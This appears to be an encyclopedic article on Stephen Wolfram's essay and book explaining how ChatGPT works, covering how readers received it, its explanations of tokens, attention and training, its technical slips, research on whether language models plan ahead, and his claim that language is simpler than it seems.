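# Stephen Wolfram's "What Is ChatGPT Doing ... and Why Does It Work?"

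## The essay, the book and how readers received them

*What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* is a long essay by Stephen Wolfram, a British-born physicist and software entrepreneur, on how the chatbot ChatGPT produces text. He published it on his website on 14 February 2023, about eleven weeks after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public. Much of the essay explains how such a program works. In the rest, Wolfram argues that ChatGPT's success shows that human language is simpler than people had supposed, and that programs of this type will always need outside help with some kinds of calculation.

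Wolfram founded the software company Wolfram Research in 1987 and still runs it. Its best-known products are Mathematica, a program for technical computing, and Wolfram|Alpha, a website that since 2009 has answered factual and mathematical questions by calculating from curated data. Both use the Wolfram Language, which he has spent decades extending. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he argued that very simple programs can produce extremely complex behaviour, and that science should study them for that reason. In the essay, he uses the Wolfram Language to demonstrate how ChatGPT works, recommends Wolfram|Alpha for the questions ChatGPT gets wrong, and takes his idea of what computation can and cannot shorten from his earlier scientific work. In the preface to the book version, Wolfram (2023) recalls programming his first neural network in 1983, "and it didn't do anything interesting".

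### From essay to book

The art and technology magazine HOLO noted the essay the day it came out, in *Stephen Wolfram Explains How ChatGPT Works (It Only Takes 20,000 Words)* (2023). Three days later, a video of Wolfram's livestreamed talk on the same material, *What is ChatGPT doing...and why does it work?* (2023), went up on YouTube. He spoke for about two and a half hours before taking questions. A copy of the video's page shows what appears to be a count of roughly 2.1 million views.

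The book followed on 9 March 2023. Wolfram Media's page for *What Is ChatGPT Doing ... and Why Does It Work?* lists it at 112 pages, for $14.95 in print and $7.99 as an ebook. Wolfram Media is the publishing unit of Wolfram's own group of companies, so the book had no outside publisher.

The essay is the first of the book's two parts. The second is a shorter piece that Wolfram had posted on 9 January 2023, *Wolfram|Alpha as the Way to Bring Computational Knowledge Superpowers to ChatGPT*. In it he asks ChatGPT questions, such as the distance from Chicago to Tokyo or the value of 3 to the power 73, and compares its wrong answers with Wolfram|Alpha's. He concludes that ChatGPT should use Wolfram|Alpha, so this part of the book argues for his own product. Later in March, in *ChatGPT Gets Its “Wolfram Superpowers”!* (2023), he announced that ChatGPT could now do this through a plugin, a type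 of add-on that OpenAI has since discontinued. Both parts of the book were free to read online before it appeared, and its copyright page prints the two web addresses.

Wolfram's 20,000-word essay starts from the observation that ChatGPT writes by adding one word at a time, each picked according to a list of probabilities. He shows that counting phrases in existing text cannot supply these probabilities, so a model is needed to estimate them. He then uses image recognition to introduce neural networks and how they are trained. Halfway through the essay, he argues that no network, however large, could do everything. He then returns to ChatGPT and describes the lists of numbers, called embeddings, that represent its text, the type of network that processes them, and how OpenAI trained it. Finally, he turns to why ChatGPT works and argues that language must follow simple rules that nobody has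 yet written down. He looks for traces of these rules in the numbers inside the model but finds mostly a mess. He closes by proposing to write such rules out as a "semantic grammar", a set of rules for which meanings can go together.

### The ideas the essay depends on

ChatGPT is a language model, a program that takes a piece of text and estimates how likely each possible next token is. A token is a whole word or a piece of one, such as "pre", "ing" or "ized". The models in the essay choose from about 50,000 tokens. Because pieces can combine freely, the model can handle rare and foreign words, and it sometimes produces new words.

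The calculation takes place in a neural network, which is in effect one very large formula. Its units, called neurons by analogy with the brain, are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and applies a fixed function f to the total. Its output is f(w·x + b), where x stands for the inputs and w for the weights. The function Wolfram mostly uses leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. For example, if a neuron has inputs of 2 and 3, weights of 0.5 and −1, and a constant of 4, the total is 1 − 3 + 4 = 2, and the neuron outputs 2. If the constant were 1, the total would be −1 and the output would be 0.

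A single neuron can do very little, but many of them in layers can approximate almost any function, given the right weights. Wolfram starts with a network of 17 neurons that finds the nearest of three points on a plane and builds up to one of 60,650 neurons that distinguishes cats from dogs. He says ChatGPT has 175 billion weights, the same number as GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model it descends from.

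Training finds these weights by trial and correction. The network starts with arbitrary weights and receives an example for which the right answer is known. A formula called the loss measures how far off the network's output is, and training then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The smallest possible network has one weight, w, and computes w times x. Suppose x is 2, the right answer is 6, and w starts at 1. The network outputs 2, which is off by 4, so the loss is 16 if it is defined as the square of the error. Calculus gives the slope of the loss at that point as −16, so the loss falls as w rises. Raising w by a tenth of the slope's size, or 1.6, brings it to 2.6. The output is then 5.2 and the loss 0.64. A few more steps bring w very close to 3.

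Training a large network repeats this for billions of weights and an enormous number of examples. Wolfram compares it to water flowing down a mountain, which will end in some lake but not necessarily the lowest one. Text is well suited to training because every passage already contains the right answers. When the end of a passage is hidden, the network should predict the hidden token. For language models, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to that token, so the loss is large when the network confidently predicts a different one. Wolfram does not discuss this loss, and his worked examples use squared errors, as above.

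Readers can run nearly all of the code in the essay, which sets it apart from most popular accounts. Wolfram could not offer this with ChatGPT, so he used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which is small enough to run on an ordinary desktop computer. One line of code fetches the model. Another gives it the words "The best thing about AI is its ability to" and returns the five most likely continuations: "learn" at 4.5%, "predict" at 3.5%, "make" at 3.2%, "understand" at 3.1% and "do" at 2.9%. A third line runs the model seven times, adding the top choice to the text each time, which extends the sentence with "learn from experience. It's not".

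In the online version, clicking any picture copies the code behind it. Le Bruyn, a mathematician who tried this a month after the book came out, found that the model, the smallest version of GPT-2, took up about 500 megabytes and that he could then complete any prompt quickly. The code is in the Wolfram Language, so a reader needs Wolfram's software to run it. The model has about 124 million weights, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's number, and its longer passages soon drift into nonsense. It also lacks the later training on human ratings that made ChatGPT a usable chatbot, so running the code shows the mechanism at work but gives little idea of how well ChatGPT writes.

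### Computational irreducibility

The essay's claims about the limits of neural networks rest on an idea from Wolfram's own research. He calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its outcome is to carry out every step. The essay also mentions rule 30, his favourite illustration of how much complexity a simple program can produce, but does not explain it.

Rule 30 works on a row of cells, each either black (1) or white (0). It produces a new row beneath the old one, and the colour of each new cell depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's left and right neighbours. These three cells can form eight patterns, and the rule fixes the new cell's colour for each.

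| Three cells above | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The name comes from the bottom line, since 00011110 is the number 30 in binary. A single black cell on a white background gives these first five rows:

```
        1
      1 1 1
    1 1 0 0 1
  1 1 0 1 1 1 1
1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

Rule 30's pattern keeps some regularity along its left edge as it grows, but the middle soon looks random. Another rule makes a new cell black whenever at least one of the three cells above it is black. From the same start, it produces a solid triangle with 2n + 1 black cells in the row after n steps, so anyone can describe its millionth row without computing the earlier ones. Wolfram thinks rule 30 allows no such shortcut, and that finding the color of a cell in the middle of its millionth row requires computing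 the rows above.

Irreducibility of this kind is much easier to illustrate than to prove, because a proof must rule out every possible shortcut, including those nobody has thought of. Wolfram therefore writes only that a process pictured in the essay is "probably" irreducible. Irreducibility matters for neural networks because their training depends on regularities. If a process has no usable regularities, a network can learn only individual cases.

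### Reception

The essay first found readers among programmers. Michael Tsai, a software developer, posted extracts on his blog on 24 February 2023 under the title *What Is ChatGPT Doing and Why Does It Work?*, and credited Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, for the link. Another developer, Philip O'Toole, called the essay "eminently readable" in *Stephen Wolfram on ChatGPT*. Le Bruyn described it as a gentle introduction.

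The most prominent praise came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The book's publisher, Wolfram Media, quotes him in *A Year in Review* (2023) as calling it "the best explanation of what ChatGPT is doing that I've seen". The same review describes the book as the publisher's best seller since *A New Kind of Science*, without giving sales figures, and says translations into 13 languages have been arranged. Wolfram Media's *Translations* page lists nine, including Chinese, Japanese, German, Arabic and Russian, with the Vietnamese edition still marked as coming soon. Foreword Reviews, an American magazine that covers independent publishers, named the book a finalist in the science and technology category of its 2023 awards. Shrikanth G reports in *The Little ChatGPT Book Endorsed by OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that Bill Gates appears with a copy in his September 2024 Netflix series.

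Readers disagreed about how hard the book is. In the longest of the signed reviews, *Stephen Wolfram, What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?*, Shaza Arif of the Centre for Aerospace & Security Studies in Islamabad praised the straightforward language but thought the book assumed a grounding in the subject and needed several readings. Villalta (2025), who had studied computer engineering, still doubted in *My Review of "What is ChatGPT doing and Why Does It Work"* that the book gave laymen the plain explanation it aimed for, though he enjoyed it and gave it three stars out of five. Britton, in *What is ChatGPT Doing?, Wolfram*, found much of the book basic and familiar because Wolfram starts from first principles, but added that it might be meant for other readers.

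These verdicts are compatible because the book's difficulty varies. Wolfram begins by counting the letters in Wikipedia's article on cats and later plots a 768-by-768 grid of weights from inside GPT-2. Few readers will find both passages suited to their level. Wolfram's company has run a study group based on the book and promised that no technical background was required. Arif's experience suggests that this is optimistic for anyone who reads the book alone.

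Britton also found the style "characteristically egotistical", took the second part as a pitch for Wolfram|Alpha, and felt that paying for two blog posts was "a bit of a scam". The complaint about self-promotion is fair, because even in the first part Wolfram repeatedly turns from ChatGPT's weaknesses to the merits of his own software. The complaint about price is weaker, since the book includes directions to the free text, although a buyer may well discover this only after paying.

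Teachers were assigning the essay within weeks. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford University, put it among the main readings for the opening session of his course on 4 April 2023, though his *Econ 295 CS323 Spring 2023 Syllabus* marks it "skim". A collection of course readings on AI policy at Open Casebook lists it as important for beginning to understand language models. Another explainer, The Pragmatic Engineer's *How does ChatGPT work?*, reprints one of its pictures.

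It is unclear how much such readers learned from the essay. One blogger, lazyexcuseforausername, responded in a post titled *What is ChatGPT Doing… And Why Does it Work?* with a short program that looks up the last two words of a phrase in a small table and picks a continuation at random. The blogger described the program as ChatGPT on a smaller scale, but Wolfram discusses such tables to show why they fail and why a neural network is needed instead.

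Few of these readers disagreed with Wolfram's account of ChatGPT or his theory of why it works. But a self-described linguist commented under the essay that the field had used a model of language that was not particularly complex since 1970, so linguists had learned nothing new from ChatGPT about how complex language is. Bill Benzon, a writer on language and the mind, objected to Wolfram's account of the machinery, especially the claim that ChatGPT is just adding one word at a time.

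## How the essay explains the writing of text

### Why counting is not enough

Wolfram first tries the simplest way to find next-token probabilities, which is to count how often each word follows another in existing text. He begins with letters. A program that picks letters at random in their usual proportions produces gibberish. If it also uses the frequencies of letter pairs, it nearly always puts "u" after "q", and a few real words appear. Using longer runs of letters produces more real words. In principle, the same method would work for words, and a program with the frequencies of long enough word sequences would amount to a ChatGPT.

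There are too many possible word sequences to estimate their probabilities by counting. English has about 40,000 reasonably common words, which makes 40,000², or 1.6 billion, possible pairs and 40,000³, or 64 trillion, possible triples. By Wolfram's estimate, the web and digitised books together hold several hundred billion words. Even if no triple occurred twice, this text would contain only about 1% of the possible triples. For sequences of 20 words, the number of possibilities is about 10^92, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Most of these sequences are nonsense, but a table of counts can't distinguish them from sensible sentences that nobody has written yet, because both have a count of zero.

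ChatGPT therefore needs a model that can estimate probabilities for text that was not in its training data. Wolfram compares this to estimating how long a cannonball takes to fall from each floor of a tower. Someone who times the fall from a few floors and fits a curve to the results can estimate the time for the other floors.

### Picking a token

The network's last layer produces a score z for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the temperature T enters at this point. Wolfram gives no formula, but the standard one is:

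p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.8, they are about 73%, 21% and 6%. Lowering the temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely, and its probability approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero.

Wolfram shows that GPT-2 soon repeats itself when it always picks the most likely token. He says that a temperature of 0.8 "seems best" for essays, but he calls this "voodoo" and stresses that it is not based on any theory.

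Researchers already knew more about this than the essay suggests. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) compared the likelihood, diversity and repetition of machine and human text, and concluded that maximising probability is the wrong aim for open-ended writing. They also found that a model's probability estimates for its thousands of unlikely tokens are unreliable, and that together these tokens have a real chance of being selected. If the bad ones have a combined probability of 1% at each step, a 200-token text has an 87% chance of containing at least one.

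Their remedy, nucleus sampling, keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up most of the probability. A 90% cut-off would remove the third token in the example above and raise the probabilities of the first two to 73% and 27%. Wolfram does not mention such cut-offs. Lowering the temperature to 0.8 shrinks the tail of unlikely tokens without removing it, which may partly explain why that setting looked good to him.

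Eight months after the essay, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token could truly occur. This explains why cut-offs help, but not why the most likely text is dull. Neither paper's findings single out 0.8, so Wolfram's figure is best read as a rule of thumb for the models and the kind of writing he had in mind.

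### Embeddings and attention

To produce the scores, the network first converts each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Wolfram explains that words used in similar contexts get similar embeddings. "Alligator" and "crocodile" are nearly interchangeable in many sentences, so their embeddings are similar, while those of "turnip" and "eagle" are very different. The network adds a second list that encodes the token's position. Without it, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would give the network the same set of inputs.

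At this stage a token's embedding depends only on the token and its position. At a given position, the word "crane" starts with the same list of numbers whether it means a bird or a machine. The network then uses attention to adjust the list to the context.

Wolfram describes attention as a way of looking back over the text and recombining the embeddings of earlier tokens "with certain weights". He does not say how the network arrives at these weights, which is the largest gap in his account of the machinery. The method comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. Each block of the network contains several attention heads, and each head multiplies a token's current list of numbers, h, by three matrices that training has set:

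q = W_Q h, k = W_K h, v = W_V h

The results are the query, the key and the value. Roughly, the query encodes what kind of information would be useful at this position, the key encodes what kind a position has to offer, and the value is the information itself. The head compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up. As *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) points out, queries and keys must therefore have the same length, while values need not. The head divides each result by the square root of that length, d, and applies softmax:

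a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

Here i is the current token, and j and m run over all tokens up to and including it. The head outputs the sum of the values v_j, each multiplied by its weight a_ij. The division keeps the numbers in a range where training is stable, according to *Do Transformers Need Three Projections?* (2026).

In the text "The cat left the mat because it", with d equal to 4, the query for "it" might give 4 with the key for "cat", 2 with "mat", 0 with "it" itself, and large negative numbers with the rest. Dividing by 2, the square root of d, gives 2, 1 and 0 for the first three, the same scores as in the temperature example. The head's output for "it" is then 67% the value of "cat", 24% that of "mat" and 9% its own, so the list of numbers for "it" now carries information about the cat.

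Training fixes the three matrices, but the head computes new attention weights for each text. This helps explain why ChatGPT can use a fact the user has mentioned only once, which Wolfram finds striking. The fact stays available in the keys and values of the tokens that stated it.

After the heads, a fully connected layer processes each token's numbers separately. The network repeats this pair of operations in block after block, then takes the final list for the last token and converts it into the scores. The data passes through once, without loops, which matters for Wolfram's later argument about computation. He gives these sizes for the two models, apart from the numbers per head, which follow by division, and the weights of GPT-2:

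| | GPT-2 (smallest) | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 12 | 96 |
| Heads in each block | 12 | 96 |
| Numbers per token | 768 | 12,288 |
| Numbers per head | 64 | 128 |
| Weights | about 124 million | 175 billion |

### Training and human ratings

Following the slope of the loss downhill is called gradient descent. For the logarithmic loss that language models use, the slope with respect to each token's score is the token's probability, minus 1 if it was the right token. Wolfram leaves out this formula.

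In the example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, suppose the text continued with the second token. Its probability was 24%, so the loss is 1.41. The slopes of the loss with respect to the three scores are 0.67, −0.76 and 0.09, so training should lower the first score, raise the second and lower the third slightly. Subtracting the slopes from the scores would raise the second token's probability from 24% to 55%. Training can change only the weights, so it uses the chain rule of calculus to work out how each weight in each layer affected the scores.

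Wolfram says ChatGPT's training used a few hundred billion words, some of them several times. Because the number of words is close to the number of weights in the network, he estimates that the computation needed for training grows roughly as the square of the network's size.

A network trained this way continues text, but its longer passages tend to wander. OpenAI therefore added a second stage, which Wolfram describes briefly and correctly. People rated the model's answers, a second network learned to predict their ratings, and OpenAI used those predictions to tune the first network. Wolfram omits a step between the two stages, in which people wrote example answers for ChatGPT to imitate.

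Wolfram first describes ChatGPT as producing what one would expect after reading billions of webpages. That is true of GPT-2 and GPT-3, but after this second stage, tuning, the probabilities also reflect what raters preferred when they judged whole answers.

### Technical slips

Several details in the essay are wrong or misleading. Wolfram says that the heads operate on different chunks of the embedding, which would mean that each of GPT-2's 12 heads receives 64 of the 768 numbers. He adds that nobody knows why splitting the embedding is a good idea. But each head in *Attention Is All You Need* applies its own matrices to the whole embedding. In GPT-2, these matrices turn the 768 numbers into 64, each of which can depend on any of the 768. The paper also says that having several heads helps because a single one would average together kinds of information that separate heads can pick out.

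Wolfram then shows a 768-by-768 grid of weights as the fully connected layer. In GPT-2, that layer expands the 768 numbers to 3,072 and reduces them to 768 again, which takes two matrices and about 4.7 million weights in each block. He may have plotted the 768-by-768 matrix just before it, which combines the outputs of the heads. If so, his description skips the fully connected layers, which hold nearly half of GPT-2's weights.

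Wolfram also says that only about 3,000 of the 50,000 tokens are whole words, which is far too low. Most of GPT-2's whole-word tokens include the space before the word, as " cat" does in his example, and leaving these out of the count could explain his figure.

Wolfram's figure of 175 billion weights for ChatGPT is an assumption. That is the size of GPT-3. OpenAI said that it built ChatGPT from a model in its GPT-3.5 series but did not publish that model's size. Wolfram also says that the model uses every weight to produce every token, which is true of GPT-2 and GPT-3 but no longer of language models in general. Many current models contain alternative versions of their fully connected layers, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token.

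None of this undermines Wolfram's outline, but a reader who tried to build a transformer from the essay would get the attention heads wrong.

### Does ChatGPT plan ahead?

ChatGPT writes one token at a time, but this does not show how far ahead it computes when producing each one. Five days after the essay, in *The idea that ChatGPT is simply “predicting” the next word* (2023), Benzon disputed a remark that Wolfram made in a video talk, though not in the essay, that ChatGPT has no global plan as it writes each word. Benzon argued that when ChatGPT writes "Once upon a time", the course of the story is already in place. The stories he had been studying went through the same five stages: an opening situation, a disturbance, a plan, its execution and a celebration. He compared this to a jazz solo, where the player does not know the coming notes but knows when the solo must end.

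Commenters replied that the model keeps no hidden plan between tokens. It receives only the text so far, so it must rebuild any plan from that text at each step. One commenter suggested asking ChatGPT to think of a number without revealing it and then answer yes-or-no questions about it. The commenter thought the model would not have chosen a number until its answers left only one possible.

Another commenter cited the chain rule of probability, which states that the probability of a whole text equals the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Picking tokens one at a time with the right probabilities is therefore equivalent to picking whole texts with the right probabilities, so a well-shaped story does not prove that a plan exists. Benzon soon accepted that ChatGPT works purely by next-token prediction, but still argued that each prediction in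 effect reassembles the plan.

The way attention works reduces the disagreement between the two sides. A transformer computes the numbers for a token only from the text up to that token, so they stay the same at every later step, and the model can use them when processing later tokens. A plan formed at an early token could therefore influence everything after it, but it could contain only what the text so far determines. Whether models form such plans is a question for experiments.

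Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguished two ways a model's computation at one token could help with later ones. The model might compute something that is useful only later, or what it computes for the current token might also be useful later. They compared normally trained models with models trained without any incentive to prepare for later tokens. On ordinary language, the results mostly supported the second explanation, though larger models did more computation specifically for later tokens. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Google's Gemma 2.

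Rhyme is a sharper test, because the last word of a couplet must rhyme with a word from the line before. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To see how the model produced that line, they trained a substitute for parts of it, built from 30 million "features" that often correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

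They then intervened in the original model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the middle of the line changed to suit the ending "habit". When they suppressed both words and added a feature for "green", the ending changed only if they did this at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting a planned word made the line end with that word in 70% of cases.

This is good evidence that one model sometimes plans a line, but weaker evidence about how often it does so, since Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are successes.

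Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for the same ability in five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They count a model as planning only if it represents a later word in a way that causes it to write that word, and the same representation shapes the words leading up to it.

The simplest task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where "an" is correct only if the noun that follows is "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest reliably produced "an" where it was needed. Suppressing the largest model's features for the upcoming noun made it do worse on these cases.

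Couplets gave a weaker result. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, and when Hanna and Ameisen altered the rhyme features at the end of the first line, it switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. But the words it then wrote before the rhyme made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original words did. The model carried the rhyme forward but did not choose the earlier words to lead up to it. Some larger models prepared short phrases such as "in the night", but planning several tokens ahead was rare.

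Other studies of open models disagree about how common planning is. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models and reports planning in all those with at least 1 billion weights, though it is weaker in small models. Altering a model's internal numbers at the last word of the first line could change the rhyme of the second. This alone is not strong evidence of planning, since it may only change which word the model is rhyming with. A better test removed the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model fill in the ending. The model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words of the second line had been leading to that rhyme.

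Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, applied a stricter test to 14 models with up to 70 billion weights. They replaced the internal numbers at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 67% of completions in Gemma-3-27B, but in 7% or fewer in each of the other 13 models. The researchers could still read information about the coming rhyme at the line break in several of those 13, but the models used the earlier rhyme word itself when producing the rhyme.

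The smallest models seem to improvise. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit" and showed no sign of having chosen "habit" before the last step. The model did sometimes plan when writing code. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to repeat Anthropic's line-break result on four models of up to 2.6 billion weights. In the two models that responded most strongly, a word inserted at the line break usually became the first word of the next line, and the rhyme did not change. Jacopin regards this as a limit on where the original finding applies, not a refutation of it.

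Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning. The model always continues from real text, which contains the preparation for a word even if the model would have failed to prepare for it. A model trained on its own output has to continue from its own earlier choices, so it may gain more from planning. Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in models tuned to follow instructions than in the untuned versions. That fits the suggestion, although such tuning often also includes imitating written answers.

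## The claim that language is simpler than it seems

Wolfram treats ChatGPT's ability to write good essays as a discovery about language. ChatGPT's network produces each token in one forward pass, without loops, so it cannot carry out a long calculation for any one token. Yet its essays read much like a person's. He concludes that writing an essay is "computationally shallower" than people had thought, not that computers suddenly became more powerful.

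Wolfram argues that if a network as simple as ChatGPT's can learn to write from examples, language must contain regularities that training can find. He calls them "laws of language", and in effect "laws of thought". ChatGPT holds them only implicitly, in its weights. If someone wrote them out, a program could do the same kind of work more directly and efficiently, and people could see how it worked. Some of these laws are rules of syntax, and a few more come from Aristotle's logic, such as the rule that if all X are Y, then anything that is not Y is not X. The rest would come from a semantic grammar.

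The meaning of "simple" shifts during the argument. A task may be simple because it takes few successive steps, because its rules have a short description, or because it can be learned from little data. Looking up a number in a telephone directory takes few steps, but the directory has no short description. Rule 30 can be described in eight bits, but if Wolfram is right, there is no shortcut through its steps. A good cipher can also have a short description, but it remains hard to learn from any amount of intercepted text.

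ChatGPT's success is direct evidence only about the number of steps. Wolfram counts about 400 layers on the longest path through the network, so a few hundred successive operations, each involving a huge number of parallel calculations, are enough to choose an acceptable next token given the text so far. But an essay of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 passes, each starting from the text that the earlier ones produced, which allows up to 400,000 successive operations. Wolfram acknowledges this outer loop, but it means that "shallow" describes the choice of each token better than the writing of an essay.

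ChatGPT offers much less support for the other two meanings. At two bytes each, its 175 billion weights fill 350 gigabytes, so the model is not a short description of language. GPT-3's training text came to about 300 billion tokens, while a child has heard perhaps 100 million words by the early teens. A system of this size shows that language can be modelled, but it doesn't show that language has few rules. Wolfram partly concedes this when he allows that there may be nothing more to say than that it happens with 175 billion weights, though he strongly suspects there is a simpler story. But the size of one model sets only an upper limit on how long a description of language needs to be, and a much shorter one might still exist.

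### Balanced parentheses

Wolfram tested how a transformer learns grammar using a toy language whose only symbols are "(" and ")". Every opening parenthesis must have a later closing one, so "(()())" is legal and "())(" is not. He trained small transformers on legal sequences, each followed by a token marking the end. A network with one block, eight heads and 128 numbers per token learned very little. A network with two blocks and about 400,000 weights converged after some 10 million examples, and further examples made its results worse.

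Even this network made mistakes. After a sequence that was already balanced, it gave a probability of 15% to ")", which is never legal there. It could complete runs of opening parentheses up to a certain length but failed on longer ones. Wolfram thinks such networks are too shallow to count reliably, and that English is easier for them because nearby words provide many hints about what fits.

Mathematical work had already found limits of this kind. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, studied transformers with "hard" attention, where each head attends only to the position with the highest score. He proved that fixing a small share of the input symbols can capture every head's attention, so that the output depends on at most a constant number of the remaining symbols, however long the input is. To apply this to balanced parentheses, he also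 makes the first fifth of the sequence all "(" and the last fifth all ")". The middle still determines whether the whole sequence is balanced, but the network ignores nearly all of it. A hard-attention network of fixed size must therefore fail once sequences are long enough.

Wolfram's network used ordinary attention, which can average over many tokens, and an average is enough for counting. Suppose a head gives equal weight to every token so far, with a value of +1 for "(" and −1 for ")". Its output is

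(number of "(" − number of ")") / n

where n is the number of tokens. After "(()(" it is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. A closing parenthesis is legal whenever the output is above zero, and the sequence may end when it is exactly zero. In principle, a single block can do this. The difficulty grows with length, because the smallest output above zero is 1/n, and the network must still tell it from zero.

Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) described how to construct a transformer that recognises this language in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*. The transformers they trained did well on it and had learned a method that closely resembled the construction. Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, developed a theory of when a transformer can handle inputs longer than those it was trained on. Under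 this theory, it can do so on tasks that need only counting and comparing counts, such as balanced parentheses of one type.

Wolfram's network therefore failed mainly because of its training. Each time it gave a 15% probability to an impossible token, the loss rose by −ln 0.85, or 0.16, so training penalised the error. Better weights existed, but his training run did not reach them. Long runs of opening parentheses may also have been rare in his examples. If a coin toss had decided each token after the first, only about 20 of 10 million sequences would have started with 20 opening parentheses. The architecture would matter more with two types of bracket, because the network would have to store which type was opened last, and a count does not record that.

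The experiment is weak evidence for a distinction between shallow language and deeper algorithms, because a shallow network can count parentheses. Hahn makes the argument better. Transformers do well on real text despite their proven limits, so models too weak for the formal languages of theoretical linguistics can still approximate natural language well. This is close to Wolfram's claim but more precise, and predates it by almost four years. It also fits ordinary experience, since people rarely nest clauses more than a few levels deep and lose track when someone does.

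### Weights per word

Wolfram also notes that ChatGPT has about as many weights as its training text has words. This suggests to him that a word carries a little less than one weight's worth of information, and he infers that the network compresses its training text only slightly. His arithmetic is right for GPT-3. At about three words to four tokens, its 300 billion training tokens are 225 billion words, or 0.78 weights per word.

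The ratio reflects how OpenAI chose to allocate its computing power. Almost a year before the essay, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that models of the time were too large for their training data. Their model, Chinchilla, had a quarter of the weights of DeepMind's earlier Gopher and was trained on over four times as much text. It performed better with about the same amount of training compute. They recommended about 20 tokens per weight. Developers have since trained small models, which take less compute to run, on many more tokens per weight. King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026) used one such model, Pythia-2.8B, in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*. It had as many training tokens as GPT-3 and less than a sixtieth of the weights.

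| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Pythia-2.8B (2023) | 2.8 billion | 300 billion | 107 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | about 1,900 |
| Qwen-3 14B (2025) | 14.8 billion | 36 trillion | about 2,400 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | about 16 |

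Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 32 billion of its weights for each token, or about one active weight for every 480 training tokens. These figures show no fixed ratio of weights to training tokens that could be a property of language. Wolfram's estimate that the computation needed for training grows with the square of a network's size does hold for models that follow Hoffmann and colleagues' recommendation, because their weights and training tokens grow in proportion.

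The ratio of training tokens to weights is a poor measure of compression, because a model does not store its training text. The later ratios, such as 2,400 tokens per weight, are therefore weak evidence that language can be compressed far more than Wolfram supposed. The loss on new text is a better measure. If the model gives a token probability p, that token can be stored in −log₂ p bits, and the average number of bits per token measures how much of the language the model has failed to predict.

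### Evidence from small models and from linguistics

Eldan and Li's *TinyStories* (2023), published three months after the essay, gives better evidence that language is simpler than it seems. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write a large collection of short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old knows, then trained very small models on the stories. Models with fewer than 10 million weights, and some with only one transformer block, wrote consistent stories several paragraphs long in nearly perfect grammar. The smallest GPT-2 is much larger but rarely does this.

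So grammar and a simple plot need less than a ten-thousandth of GPT-3's weights when the subject matter is narrow. This is the best support for Wolfram's view if "simpler" means having a short description, though 10 million numbers are still far from a list of rules anyone could read. It also suggests that most of a large model's weights serve its vocabulary, range of styles and knowledge of the world. The evidence is complicated by the fact that larger models wrote the stories, and their text is more uniform than what children hear.

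In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2024) similarly separate formal competence (knowing a language's rules and patterns) from functional competence (using language to reason and deal with the world). In people, the two depend on different parts of the brain. The language models they reviewed had largely acquired formal competence, but their functional competence was much less reliable. Wolfram does not separate the two when he moves from laws of language to laws of thought. Fluent text is evidence about formal competence, but it provides little evidence about how simple thinking is.

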